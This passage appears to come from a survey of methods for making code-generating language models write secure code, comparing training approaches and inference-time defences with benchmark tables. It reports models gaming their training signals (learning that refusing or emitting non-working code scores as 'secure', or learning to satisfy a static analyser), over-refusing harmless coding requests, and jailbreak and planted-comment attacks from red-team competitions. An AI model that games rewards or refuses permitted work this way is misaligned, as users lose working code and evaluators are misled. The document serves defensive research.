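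The researchers then select the best pairs of each kind. They drop security pairs with syntax errors, near-duplicates, and repairs in which the model skipped the unchanged parts. To select utility pairs, they first train the model on security pairs alone and save a copy every 100 steps. If a normal answer becomes less likely across these copies while the matching repair becomes more likely, the security training is probably damaging the model's ability to give that answer, so the pair is worth keeping. They rank the candidates by how closely the fall in one likelihood matches the rise in the other, keep the top two for each security pair, and discard the weakest fifth of those. The final set has about 10,000 entries, roughly seven times as many as SafeCoder's.

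### The loss

ProSec trains on both kinds of pair with SimPO, a common form of preference optimisation:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the task, $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to an answer $y$. Dividing by the number of tokens $|y|$ turns each log-probability into an average per token. Without this step, answers would score worse just for being longer, which would put repairs at a disadvantage because they often add code.

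Xu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1.5 and the margin $\gamma$ to 0.5. Suppose the average log-probability per token is −0.5 for the secure answer and −0.6 for the insecure one. The secure answer already scores higher, but the gap of 0.1 is too small to meet the margin, and the loss is 0.88. If training widens the gap to 1, the loss falls to 0.31. The localised loss used for the task vectors has the same form but counts only the tokens that differ.

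### Results

The security test uses 694 tasks from CyberSecEval, part of Meta's Purple Llama project. Xu and colleagues chose combinations of programming language and CWE that SafeCoder's data also covers. To compare the two datasets fairly, they also trained the same finished models on SafeCoder's pairs.

| Model and training data | Vulnerability rate | pass@1, HumanEval in several languages | pass@1, MXEval |
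|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3-mini | 50.6% | 32.4% | 40.5% |
| Phi3-mini, SafeCoder's data | 44.7% | 28.9% | 41.8% |
| Phi3-mini, ProSec | 33.5% | 34.2% | 44.0% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 52.0% | 24.9% | 34.5% |
| CodeLlama-7B, SafeCoder's data | 40.3% | 27.8% | 35.3% |
| CodeLlama-7B, ProSec | 26.0% | 29.0% | 39.9% |

According to the abstract, the ProSec models are 25.2% to 35.4% more secure than models trained on SafeCoder's data. These figures are relative reductions, equal to 11 and 14 percentage points.

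Some of ProSec's advantage comes from having more data. In a smaller test with Phi3-mini, the vulnerability rate was 33.1% with SafeCoder's data, 28.9% with a same-sized sample of ProSec's data, and 25.0% with all of ProSec's data. So the quality and the quantity of the pairs each account for about half of the difference.

Three other small models improved less, by 7 to 12 points. Nearly all of Phi4-mini's improvement was in C and C++, and its rates for Java, JavaScript and Python barely changed.

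### A model that looks secure because it no longer works

Xu and colleagues also varied the share of utility pairs in the training data. The results below use their own selection of pairs and the smaller test.

| Utility pairs used | Vulnerability rate | pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| No security training | 40.8% | 42.8% |
| 10% | 5.9% | 15.3% |
| 30% | 27.5% | 42.1% |
| 70% | 25.6% | 45.1% |

The model trained on the fewest utility pairs had by far the lowest vulnerability rate in the paper, but it had also lost almost two thirds of its ability to solve ordinary exercises. CyberSecEval does not run the programs, so code that does nothing useful can pass.

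The paper doesn't describe what this model wrote, but the SimPO loss suggests how it could have broken. The loss depends only on the gap in likelihood between the secure and insecure answers, so training can widen the gap by making both less likely, as long as the insecure one falls further. Since the two answers share most of their code, this also makes ordinary code less likely.

The table doesn't show a steady trade between security and function, however. Going from 30% to 70% of the utility pairs improved both.

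### Whether the test reused the training tool

Xu and colleagues describe their analyser only as one commonly used in earlier work, but they cite the paper that introduced CyberSecEval and follow its scoring. They therefore almost certainly used the same tool to identify vulnerable code in both training and testing. As with SafeCoder, some of the improvement may come from the model learning to pass the tool's checks.

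Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) provide a partial check in *PurpCode*, where they applied ProSec to a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, with help from one of ProSec's creators. The share of secure programs rose from 39.6% to 52.1% on CodeLMSec, a benchmark that uses CodeQL. On CWEval's Python tasks, the rate of code that was both secure and functional rose from 48% to 56%.

The CWEval result is more informative. According to *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a program fails CWEval's security test only if it behaves insecurely when attacked, whatever its code looks like. But every score Liu and colleagues report on these tasks is a multiple of 4%, which suggests there were 25 tasks with one answer each, so the improvement would amount to two more tasks. ProSec probably makes models more secure, but the size of the improvement is less certain than its own test suggests.

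### Tempting tasks and adaptive attackers

ProSec's tasks make a mistake likely without requesting insecure code or deceiving the model. The rewriting rules forbid such requests, so the training data shouldn't include a comment that asks for a short encryption key. It also has nothing like a variable renamed to mislead or a false claim that the program has already cleaned its input.

Another difference is that ProSec trains on mistakes collected from the model before this training, while an attacker searches for text that still makes the finished model fail. INSEC's search requires only the model's outputs, so it could run unchanged on a ProSec-trained model. Xu and colleagues report no such experiment, and Tessa and colleagues did not include ProSec when they tested defences with reworded prompts.

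Xu and colleagues suggest that future versions should keep collecting new answers as the model changes. That would help with the model's new mistakes, but preparing it for an attacker requires someone to play that role during training. Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) train an attacker and a defender against each other in *Peer Pressure*, although their defender reviews code instead of writing it.

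### Localised preference optimisation

Saqib and colleagues also prompted for insecure code, but from GPT-4o instead of the model they were training. They combined 534 descriptions of security issues with 75 Python libraries that are easy to misuse. For each of 10,000 combinations, they had GPT-4o write an insecure program, a repaired version and an explanation of the flaw. The resulting dataset covers 431 types of weakness, compared with 25 in SafeCoder's data.

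CodeQL and Bandit still found a security issue in 37.4% of the programs GPT-4o had repaired. After GPT-4o revised its code once in response to their findings, the share fell to 12.7%. Three rounds of revision reduced it to 9.4%, but the programs became needlessly complicated, and a model trained on them was slightly worse at both security and ordinary programming.

In training, the model first learns to explain the likely flaw before writing the secure program. Localised preference optimisation (LPO), the method behind the task vectors, then makes the secure version more likely than the insecure one. The table shows the share of valid programs written for the SecurityEval benchmark that have at least one security issue, and pass@1 on ordinary Python exercises.

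| Model | Insecure, untrained | Insecure, first stage only | Insecure, LPO | pass@1, untrained | pass@1, first stage only | pass@1, LPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2-2.7B | 56.0% | 29.3% | 20.9% | 47.0% | 50.5% | 51.3% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 55.6% | 31.1% | 15.6% | 30.4% | 36.5% | 37.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.6% | 27.4% | 14.7% | 27.4% | 37.1% | 28.7% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 56.3% | 31.6% | 11.4% | 33.2% | 38.2% | 38.9% |

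SafeCoder's models had issues in about half of their programs on this test. They look much worse here than in SafeCoder's own evaluation partly because Saqib and colleagues count every issue the tools find, not just the weakness that the task targets.

The data accounts for more than half of each improvement, and the localised loss accounts for most of the rest. When Saqib and colleagues used plain SimPO in the second stage on StarCoder2, 32.0% of programs had issues, no better than after the first stage. Plain SimPO worked well in ProSec, so the localised loss isn't always necessary. ProSec's pairs come from the target model and include utility pairs, and either difference might explain why plain SimPO worked there.

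LPO can also make a model appear more secure by making it worse at programming. Removing the part of the loss that rewards the model for still predicting the unchanged tokens further reduced StarCoder2's share of insecure programs, from 11.4% to 8.0%, but also reduced pass@1 from 38.9% to 27.4%. Saqib and colleagues explain that a model can satisfy the loss with incoherent code, which an analyser may accept as secure. Leaving out the explanations reduced pass@1 even more, to 18.8%.

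They also tested whether the training carries over to new weaknesses, by removing from the training data every CWE that appears in two of the benchmarks. StarCoder2 then had issues in 16.6% of its SecurityEval programs, down from the original 56.3%. SafeCoder did much worse on unfamiliar weaknesses. But the data covered so many types that close relatives of the removed ones probably remained.

CodeQL and Bandit helped produce the training data and also scored the tests, so the caution about ProSec applies here too. GPT-4o, with a prompt that mentioned security, had issues in 53.2% of its SecurityEval programs, while the StarCoder2 model trained on GPT-4o's examples had issues in 11.4%. Yet StarCoder2 solved only 39% of the ordinary exercises, compared with 88% for GPT-4o. StarCoder2 may well have learned to avoid what the two analysers flag, but it's unlikely to be better than GPT-4o at security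 in general.

### PurpCode: rules, then rewards

PurpCode trains most directly against attack prompts. Liu and colleagues at the University of Illinois built it for the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, where five university teams defended code models and five others attacked them. It was the winning defence, and covers both insecure Python code and requests for malicious code.

An analyser confirmed a flaw in 7,288 of about 92,000 collected code samples. From these 7,288, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 69,000 prompts likely to lead a model to the same flaws. Some prompts describe only what the program should do, some name an insecure function, and others supply the harmless beginning of a program whose natural continuation is insecure.

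To make some of them harder to recognise, the researchers added 11,000 single-message and 5,000 multi-turn jailbreaks aimed at insecure code. These included attacks that an automated search had found against Llama 3.3 70B. Standard jailbreak methods aim for a sentence in which the model agrees to help, so Liu and colleagues changed the search's target to a sentence that named the flaw.

In the first training stage, called rule learning, the model answers each prompt up to eight times while shown the relevant security rules. For a task that loads a YAML file, a rule might recommend the safe loading function, which Kimi-K3 left out in the earlier case. Automatic checks select an answer that is secure and useful, and the model trains on it without those specific rules, so that it learns to recall them unaided.

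The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. PurpCode uses a method called GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt. An answer with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. CodeGuru checks the answers to security prompts, and unit tests check the answers to ordinary coding tasks. A language model judges whether an answer helps with malicious activity or refuses a harmless question.

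At first, secure answers earned 1 and all others 0, and the model learned that an answer without code is always secure. Liu and colleagues then reserved the full reward for answers that contain secure code and gave refusals 0.8. This reduces the problem, but the model still earns more on average by refusing any prompt where it writes secure code less than 80% of the time. Only the other tasks in the mixture discourage this, by penalising unnecessary refusals.

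The researchers applied several methods to the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Test | Untrained | SafeCoder | ProSec | PurpCode, rule learning only | PurpCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval: secure | 64.9% | 74.4% | 75.5% | 68.2% | 76.6% |
| CodeLMSec: secure | 39.6% | 97.9% | 52.1% | 54.7% | 98.4% |
| CWEval, Python: secure and functional | 48.0% | 20.0% | 56.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% |
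| Harmless coding requests answered with secure code | 83.9% | 51.1% | 96.3% | 84.7% | 97.3% |
| Ordinary exercises (HumanEval+): pass@1 | 79.9% | 48.8% | 82.3% | 81.1% | 82.4% |

PurpCode improved by almost 59 points on CodeLMSec but by only one task on CWEval. This is probably because the reward for security prompts seems to depend on whether CodeGuru flags the code, not on whether the program works. The gap between SafeCoder's results is even larger. Liu and colleagues attribute its high security scores largely to refusals, which these tests count as secure. However, they were comparing SafeCoder with their own method, and Xu and colleagues saw no comparable damage when they trained other models on SafeCoder's data.

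Patir and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning can fail to distinguish refusing from secure coding. For example, in the PurpCode paper, a user asks for a program that sends an email and wants security measures left out, and the model declines. A secure program with a short explanation would have been more useful. However, PurpCode answered almost all of the harmless coding requests with secure code.

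### PurpCode under attack

In the competition, each attacking team could hold 200 conversations with a model to look for weaknesses, then submit up to 200 new ones designed to make it fail. Liu and colleagues tested other models on 1,000 conversations from the final round, all of which had targeted an 8-billion-parameter version of PurpCode.

| Model | Secure under red-team conversations |
|---|---|
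| Qwen2.5-14B, untrained | 47.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ProSec | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, SafeCoder | 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, PurpCode, rule learning only | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, PurpCode | 79.3% |
| PurpCode-32B | 77.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.3% |
| o4-mini | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 48.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.2% |

This is better evidence than an ordinary benchmark because people adapted these conversations to a model with the same kind of training. However, the attackers had no chance to adapt them to the larger versions, and more than a fifth still succeeded against those versions. CodeGuru supplied both the training reward and the scores, and refusals counted as successes for the defence. The commercial models in the table date from 2025.

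The results also don't show how much the jailbreaks in the training data helped. Reinforcement learning raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score by 20 points, but it raised the CodeLMSec score by more than twice as much, even though CodeLMSec contains no jailbreaks. None of the paper's main experiments leaves the jailbreaks out of training to measure their effect. When Štorek and colleagues trained models on examples of their renaming attack, the models remained vulnerable.

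For malicious requests, Liu and colleagues ran a wider set of attacks. The figures are the share each model resisted. Two of the attacks need token probabilities, which Claude's interface didn't provide.

| Attack | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B | Claude Sonnet 4 | PurpCode-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain malicious requests | 91.8% | 96.1% | 95.7% | 99.8% |
| Public jailbreak templates | 96.3% | 97.8% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
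| ArtPrompt (templates) | 77.3% | 88.5% | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| h4rm3l (templates) | 86.6% | 89.4% | 95.6% | 93.9% |
| AutoDAN (search) | 74.5% | 91.3% | – | 95.5% |
| LAA (search) | 14.1% | 63.9% | – | 95.7% |
| ActorAttack (several turns) | 70.1% | 54.1% | 95.1% | 87.8% |

The two search attacks do adapt to the model under test, and PurpCode resisted them well. It did worst against the multi-turn attack, which the researchers suggest may be because its reinforcement learning used only single messages. But the model should refuse all of these requests, and refusing doesn't help with insecure code. The paper has no equivalent search for text that makes PurpCode answer a harmless request with insecure code.

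### Rewards from running the code

Reinforcement learning can only teach what its reward measures. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) combines unit tests (weighted 0.6) with a penalty for problems that Bandit finds (weighted 0.4). In a pilot, Bandit found no problems in any of the programs, so the security part of the reward was the same for all of them.

*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) uses a trained model instead of an analyser to judge whether code is vulnerable. It reports an "effective safety rate" that gives less credit for secure programs that don't work.

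A more direct solution is to run the program and attack it. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) do this in *SecureVibe* with a coding agent based on Qwen 3.5 35B. Before training, the agent was less than half as likely as one based on GPT-5.6 Sol to plan and test for a task's security problem, on tasks where both produced working code. The researchers' supervised training therefore includes examples of identifying unstated security requirements and writing security tests, as well as examples of secure programs.

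In the reinforcement learning that follows, each attempt earns a reward according to how far it gets:

| Result of the attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| No change to the code | −1 |
| A change that the system cannot apply | −0.75 |
| Fails both the functional and the security tests | −0.5 |
| Passes only the functional tests | 0.5 |
| Passes both | 1 |

Unlike PurpCode's reward, this one gives the agent no incentive to stop writing code. Training also compares each attempt's reward with the others in its group, so working but insecure code can become less likely even though its reward is positive. If three of four attempts work but are insecure and the fourth works and is secure, the rewards are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The secure attempt then has an advantage of about 1.7, and each of the others about −0.6.

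If all the attempts work but are insecure, they earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing. For these cases, Wang, Peng and colleagues developed an alternative that uses the same model as both teacher and student. Only the teacher gets hints about the weakness, and training moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's. This improves security more, but it reduced the share of working programs on the benchmarks used for training.

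The best SecureVibe model raised the secure-and-functional rate on BaxBench by 6.9 points. For weakness types absent from the training data, the gains were 7.1 points on BaxBench and 11.5 on SusVibes. The agent's solve rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of general software problems, also rose by up to 4.1 points.

These gains are much smaller than the 20 to 45 points that ProSec and LPO report for some models, but they probably matter more because they count only programs that both work and withstand an attack, on tasks that involve whole applications or repositories. Success on short functions doesn't guarantee success on these larger tasks. *SecPI* (2026), which trains models to reason about security before they answer, found clear gains on CWEval but weak results on BaxBench. It attributes the weak results to training only on self-contained coding problems.

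The supply of tasks with reliable security tests limits this kind of training. *AuraForge* (2026) converts real vulnerability fixes into 679 such tasks in three languages, covering 177 types of weakness. Its generated tests detect as many flaws as human-written ones, with 83% fewer false alarms. The paper uses them for supervised training and leaves their use as rewards to later work.

Executable tests correct the model's tendency to satisfy an analyser, but SecureVibe still trains and evaluates its agent on ordinary feature descriptions rather than adversarial prompts. The projects contain no planted misleading comments or rule files. Adding them would be easy, because the tests and rewards could stay the same.

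## Defences applied when code is generated

Most companies that build coding tools on GPT or Claude can't retrain the model. They can still change what it reads, restrict the tokens it writes, or check and revise the finished code. These inference-time defences don't change the model's weights, so a company can update the defences as soon as someone discovers a new type of flaw. But each defence takes some text as input, and an attacker who controls part of that text may be able to weaken the defence.

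### Asking for secure code

The simplest defence is a sentence in the prompt that asks for secure code. It adds a few tokens and can be used with any model. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*, tested such a request on six commercial models in August 2026. A judge model rated 21.8% of their programs safe without the request and 84.3% with it. Four open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters improved less, from 17.8% to 33.9%.

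The starting figures are low because some of the tasks, which come from the CyberNative collection, explicitly request something unsafe. One example is copying text with `strcpy`, a C function that doesn't check whether the text fits in its destination. A model that complies is doing what the user asked, so these figures don't reflect normal vulnerability rates.

However, when the CyberNative tasks combined a request for an unsafe function with a request for secure code, as a prompt might after an attack, the six commercial models usually put security first. GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct usually didn't when Jenko and colleagues tried a similar request for security against INSEC. The tests aren't equivalent, because nobody had optimised the CyberNative tasks to get past a defence. A request for security may also help less against a renamed variable, since nothing in the prompt openly conflicts with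 it.

The judge is a small Qwen model that the researchers trained for this purpose, and it doesn't run the code. It agreed with human labels on 84% of 142 generated Python programs but missed 13 of the 60 insecure ones. On CWEval, which runs the code, six open models had ten attempts at each task. They produced at least one working, secure program for 49.7% of tasks without the request and 61.9% with it.

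### Self-criticism

A user can also ask the model to criticise its own code and improve it. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *MACGEN*, cite an earlier finding by Tony and colleagues that several rounds of this significantly reduce security weaknesses. Xu, Wu and colleagues tested a version with two stages on the four smaller open models:

1. The model writes a program and looks for weaknesses in it. It then describes the suspected flaw and the protection that would remove it.
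2. In a fresh conversation, the model receives the task, the program and its own notes, and writes a new version.

Having the model review its draft and then write a second program raised the share of safe programs from 17.8% to 54.9%. When the review notes contained only the description of the protection, the share was 50.6%, so the diagnosis added little. The user pays for all three steps, and the model won't repair a flaw that it misses in the review. A planted comment claiming that the input is already clean could mislead the review as well as the draft, because the same model reads the comment both times.

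### Naming the risks before coding

BRACE, the method that Xu, Wu and colleagues propose, looks for risks before any code exists:

1. A selector model reads the task and lists a few CWEs that could arise in the code.
2. A program checks the CWE numbers against the official catalogue and discards any that don't exist. It replaces the selector's explanations with the catalogue's descriptions and advice.
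3. The coding model receives the original task followed by this advice.

The table shows the share of programs judged safe, averaged over C++, Java and Python.

| Model | Task only | Request for secure code | BRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.4% | 93.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.9% | 83.3% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.4% | 71.1% | 90.6% |
| Four smaller open models | 17.8% | 33.9% | 91.2% |

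Two further tests on the smaller models suggest why this works. When the prompt listed randomly chosen CWEs, only 44.2% of programs were safe. When it listed the right CWEs, but only by number and name, 88.0% were safe. Apparently the models could already avoid most of these flaws, but the prompt had to identify them. Long lists don't help, however. When the prompt contained 100 CWEs, the share of safe C++ programs fell below 40%.

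Much of BRACE's lead over self-criticism may come from having a stronger model look for the risks, rather than from looking for them first. Its selector was Gemma-4-31B, which is larger than any of the four models that criticised themselves. On CWEval tasks, Gemma-4-31B included the correct CWE among its first three suggestions 58% of the time, compared with 33% for Qwen3-8B and 9% for Gemma-3-4B.

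A program rated safe by the judge may also differ from what the user requested. In one example from the paper, the task is to store a text of 21 characters in an array with room for 20, then copy it to a smaller array. The program written with BRACE avoids the overflow partly by shortening the text.

Tests that run the code show smaller gains. On CWEval, BRACE raised the share of tasks with at least one working and secure program in ten attempts to 69.6%. On BaxBench, with one attempt per task, Gemma-4-31B wrote a working and secure program for 33.8% of tasks without help, 37.3% when asked for secure code and 42.2% with BRACE. About two thirds of BRACE's improvement came from tasks in Go, and the rate for JavaScript rose by less than one percentage point. The share of programs that worked, secure or not, fell from 65.9% to 62.0%.

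BRACE takes about twice as long as a plain request for secure code, or 1.5 to 1.9 times as long if the risk analysis is already stored from an earlier run. An attacker could use the task description to make the selector pick the wrong weaknesses. The catalogue limits the damage because only its entries reach the coding model, not the attacker's sentences. The test with random CWEs gives a rough idea of how much harm a misled selector would do. A company could protect the selector from text planted in project files by showing it only the user's request, but the selector would then have less information about the project. In either case, the selector can't predict flaws that arise only from how the model writes the code.

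Other defences retrieve advice from a collection. CodeGuarder adds the causes of known vulnerabilities and examples of secure code to the prompt. RESCUE first has the model write a draft and analyse its possible flaws, then uses both to search for rules and a secure example. In tests by Yu and colleagues, GPT-4o's secure-and-functional rate on CWEval rose from 50.4% to 54.6% with CodeGuarder and to 67.2% with RESCUE. CodeGuarder made the code more secure but reduced the share of working programs from 80.7% to 71.4%. Xu, Wu and colleagues found that RESCUE took about three times as long as a plain security request. An attacker could also poison the collection, and Patir and colleagues point out that the model may not apply the advice it receives.

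### Required and forbidden tokens

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a separate procedure called decoding picks one. A defender can change this procedure to require or forbid certain text, whatever the prompt contains. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) develops this approach and introduces the CodeGuard+ benchmark to test it.

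Suppose a C program has to turn a number into text:

```c
char s[32];

sprintf(s, "%f", x);              // no limit on length
snprintf(s, sizeof s, "%f", x);   // stops when s is full
```

A very large number can take more than 300 characters, so `sprintf` may write past the end of the array. A defender could require the text `snprintf` and forbid `sprintf`. The search, called constrained beam sampling, then works as follows:

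1. Keep several unfinished programs.
2. Extend each one by sampling likely next tokens, leaving out any that would lead to `sprintf`.
3. Also extend each one with the next token of `snprintf`, even if the model considers it unlikely.
4. Group the candidates by how much of the required text they contain, and keep the most likely ones from each group.
5. Repeat until the programs are finished. If one lacks `snprintf`, discard it and generate another.

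Step 4 groups the candidates because a forced token usually makes a program less probable. Ranking all the candidates together would tend to favour those without forced tokens, and the required text might never appear.

Fu and colleagues wrote such constraints for 91 tasks covering 34 CWEs. For 42 tasks, the constraint is to use a safe library function. Other tasks need a template, such as a check that an array index lies between zero and the array's size, with variable names taken from the prompt. The table compares the results with those from ordinary token sampling and from the same beam search without constraints.

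| Model | Secure and functional, usual sampling | Secure and functional, beams only | Secure and functional, constraints | Works, beams only | Works, constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2.7B | 26.1% | 33.8% | 51.3% | 61.4% | 61.1% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 38.9% | 46.1% | 59.6% | 77.6% | 70.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 46.5% | 49.9% | 58.5% | 82.2% | 72.2% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 44.5% | 49.0% | 60.9% | 81.7% | 69.8% |

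Keeping several candidates helped even without constraints, mostly because more programs worked. Adding the constraints broke some working programs, but made enough programs secure to more than make up for this.

All four models did better with constraints than GPT-4 did without them (47.5%), but the comparison is uneven because the researchers knew which weakness each task tests and wrote the constraints to match. They say that an undergraduate security course is enough preparation for writing the constraints. That may be true, but a developer would first have to notice that the task needs a constraint.

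A constraint can ensure that certain text appears, but not that the text makes the code secure. A call to `snprintf` with the wrong size can still overflow the array. Fu and colleagues mention a check for a valid pointer, which is useless if it comes after the program has used the pointer. Misplaced code like this contributed to the failure of a second method they tried, which uses gradients to adjust all the tokens of a program together. StarCoder2-3B's secure-and-functional rate with this method was 39.6%, lower than with beams alone.

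Constrained decoding is of little use against missing permission checks and leaked data, because there is no suitable text to require or forbid. For example, a website might show a customer an invoice when given its number. The secure version checks that the invoice belongs to the logged-in customer. The insecure version only lacks that check, so it contains no dangerous function that a defender could forbid. The defender can't simply require the check either, since its wording depends on how each project stores owners and logins.

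The method needs control over every token, so Fu and colleagues applied it only to open models. It can also be slow, because the model has to try again whenever an output doesn't meet the constraints. Fu and colleagues allowed up to 100 attempts to get ten valid programs. Patir and colleagues describe a newer tool, SCodeGen, that enforces several constraints at close to normal speed.

Adversarial text in a prompt can't override a decoding constraint, because the constraint isn't part of the prompt. An INSEC comment designed to elicit `sprintf` would fail if the defender had forbidden that function, but the attacker could target a different unsafe function, or `snprintf` with the wrong size. Fu and colleagues didn't test any attacks.

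### Revision with advice from programmers

Defences that act on finished code can respond to flaws that nobody foresaw. *Inference-Time Safety for Code LLMs via Retrieval-Augmented Revision* (Mukherjee and Hellendoorn, 2026) presents SOSecure, which uses discussions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The researchers collected answers and comments that mention security, provided that the answer or one of its comments had at least one upvote.

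SOSecure searches this collection for the five answers whose code shares the most distinctive words with the new program. Matching words works well because programmers' warnings often concern a particular function or setting. The model then receives its code with the discussions and either revises the code or leaves it unchanged.

In one case, a web application stored user data with Python's `pickle` module, which can run an attacker's code when it loads a file. The retrieved discussion explained why a website should avoid running code dynamically and use safer data formats, though it didn't warn about `pickle`. GPT-4 then switched to JSON, a plain data format, which it hadn't done when asked to revise the code without the discussion.

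The table shows how often GPT-4 removed a flaw that CodeQL or Bandit had flagged.

| Flagged programs | No security advice | Told the CWE | SOSecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALLM, Python | 49.1% | 58.5% | 71.7% |
| LLMSecEval, Python | 56.5% | 69.6% | 91.3% |
| LMSys, Python from real conversations | 37.5% | 45.8% | 96.7% |
| LLMSecEval, C | 53.3% | 60.0% | 73.3% |

On the LMSys programs, asking GPT-4 to revise its code without the discussions fixed only 41.2%, so most of the improvement there came from the discussions. The evidence from the other sets is weaker because their percentages match totals of only 53, 23 and 15 flagged programs. If those totals are right, SOSecure fixed just two more C programs than naming the CWE did. The first column also shows that many flaws disappeared without any security advice.

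The analysers found no new flaws in the revised programs, but Mukherjee and Hellendoorn had no functional tests for most of them. They read ten revised programs from each dataset and saw nothing broken. A revision that removed a useful feature along with the flaw would still count as a fix. Some advice was also out of date, such as recommendations to use deprecated versions of an encryption protocol.

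The defence requires one extra model call with a longer prompt. The prompt contains the code and the discussions, so a comment hidden elsewhere in the project would reach this step only if the model had copied it into the program. However, anyone can post bad advice on Stack Overflow, and a post needs only one vote to enter the collection. The model might ignore such advice, but the researchers didn't test whether it would.

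### Rewriting the prompt to match repaired code

*PromSec* (Nazzal, Khalil and colleagues, 2024) uses the flaws in finished code to improve the prompt:

1. A language model writes a program, and a static analyser checks it.
2. If the analyser finds flaws, PromSec converts the program into a graph, such as a tree that shows how its statements and expressions fit together.
3. A neural network edits the graph to remove weaknesses while trying to keep the program's function.
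4. PromSec turns the edited graph back into code and asks the language model for a detailed prompt that could have produced it.
5. The language model writes a new program from this prompt, and the cycle repeats until the number of flaws is low enough.

The network works on graphs because it learns through small adjustments, and there is no direct way to calculate how a small change to a prompt would affect the resulting code's security.

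Each further round requires an analyser run, a graph repair and two calls to the language model. Because the new prompt describes the repaired program and not the user's original request, a requirement that the first program missed can be lost permanently. An attacker's text can be lost in the same way, but if it caused a flaw in the first program that the analyser doesn't recognise, the new prompt may describe the same insecure design.

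### Review by several agents

MACGen, by Yu and colleagues, combines security advice before coding with a review afterwards. It gives a language model four roles:

1. A planner lists the steps needed to make the program work, and a coder writes a first draft from the plan.
2. A security advisor looks for risks in the task, the plan and the draft. It searches official coding standards for relevant rules and turns them into instructions for this program. It also removes instructions that conflict with what the program has to do.
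3. The coder writes the program again, following the plan and the instructions.
4. A reviewer checks function and security separately and can return the program for correction up to twice.

Each role in MACGen receives only the documents it needs, not the full conversation. Yu and colleagues describe two reviewers who shared a conversation. The first commented on security, and the second, who was supposed to check functionality, then also wrote about security. The second reviewer missed a bug in which the program looked up a path that didn't exist yet and so lost the location where it should have saved a file. When the researchers gave MACGen's roles the full history, GPT-4o-mini's score on CWEval fell by 20 points.

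| Benchmark and model | Works, direct prompt | Works, MACGen | Secure and functional, direct prompt | Secure and functional, MACGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval, GPT-4o | 80.7% | 79.8% | 50.4% | 70.6% |
| BaxBench, GPT-4o | 45.7% | 49.7% | 21.2% | 31.1% |
| BaxBench, GPT-5.1 | 45.2% | 62.5% | 35.7% | 51.5% |
| BaxBench, Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.2% | 79.3% | 42.4% | 61.2% |

With MACGen, GPT-4o's gain on CWEval came entirely from better security. For the two newer models on BaxBench, most of the gain came from more programs working. Among working programs, the share that were secure rose only from 79% to 82% for GPT-5.1, and from 73% to 77% for Claude Sonnet 5.

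The researchers also tested each role separately on CWEval with GPT-4o. The secure-and-functional rate was 54.6% when only the planner was added to the coder, 62.2% with only the reviewer, and 66.4% with only the security advisor. The advisor helped most, which fits BRACE's result that a model benefits from knowing the specific risks. But on its own it reduced the share of working programs by almost seven percentage points. Adding the planner and reviewer recovered nearly all of that loss.

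On 25 Python tasks, MACGen took about 28 seconds and cost about 3.6 cents per task at GPT-4o's prices. INDICT, an older system whose reviewers share a conversation, took over three and a half minutes and cost about 19 cents per task. On BaxBench with Claude Sonnet 5, INDICT's secure-and-functional rate was only 1.5 points lower than MACGen's.

Text planted in the task description could influence several of MACGen's roles directly and reach the others through the plan. The advisor skips its analysis when a task appears to carry no security risk. This saves time on ordinary exercises, but an attacker might try to make a risky task look harmless. The official standards would be harder to poison than a collection of public posts. Yu and colleagues leave static analysers and attack tests to future work, so the reviewer's approval of a program still rests only on a language model's assessment.

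### Scanning code before accepting it

Meta's CodeShield is a guardrail that checks code written by language models using static analysis, without relying on a language model to judge it. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes it as part of an open-source set of guardrails that Meta uses in its own products. CodeShield has rules for more than 50 CWEs and covers seven or eight programming languages (the paper gives both numbers).

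The researchers illustrate its use with a coding agent that has to filter users by email domain. The agent finds a popular web post with code that joins strings into an SQL query, like the first version of the customer lookup. PromptGuard, another of the guardrails, scans incoming text for jailbreaks and lets the post through because its example is insecure but not malicious. CodeShield then rejects the agent's code, and the agent rewrites it until the scan finds no problems.

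CodeShield scans code in two stages. The first takes about 60 milliseconds, and CodeShield sends anything suspicious to the second, which takes about 300. Around 90% of programs need only the first stage, so a developer would rarely notice the delay. The second stage can correct false alarms, but it doesn't run on programs that passed the first.

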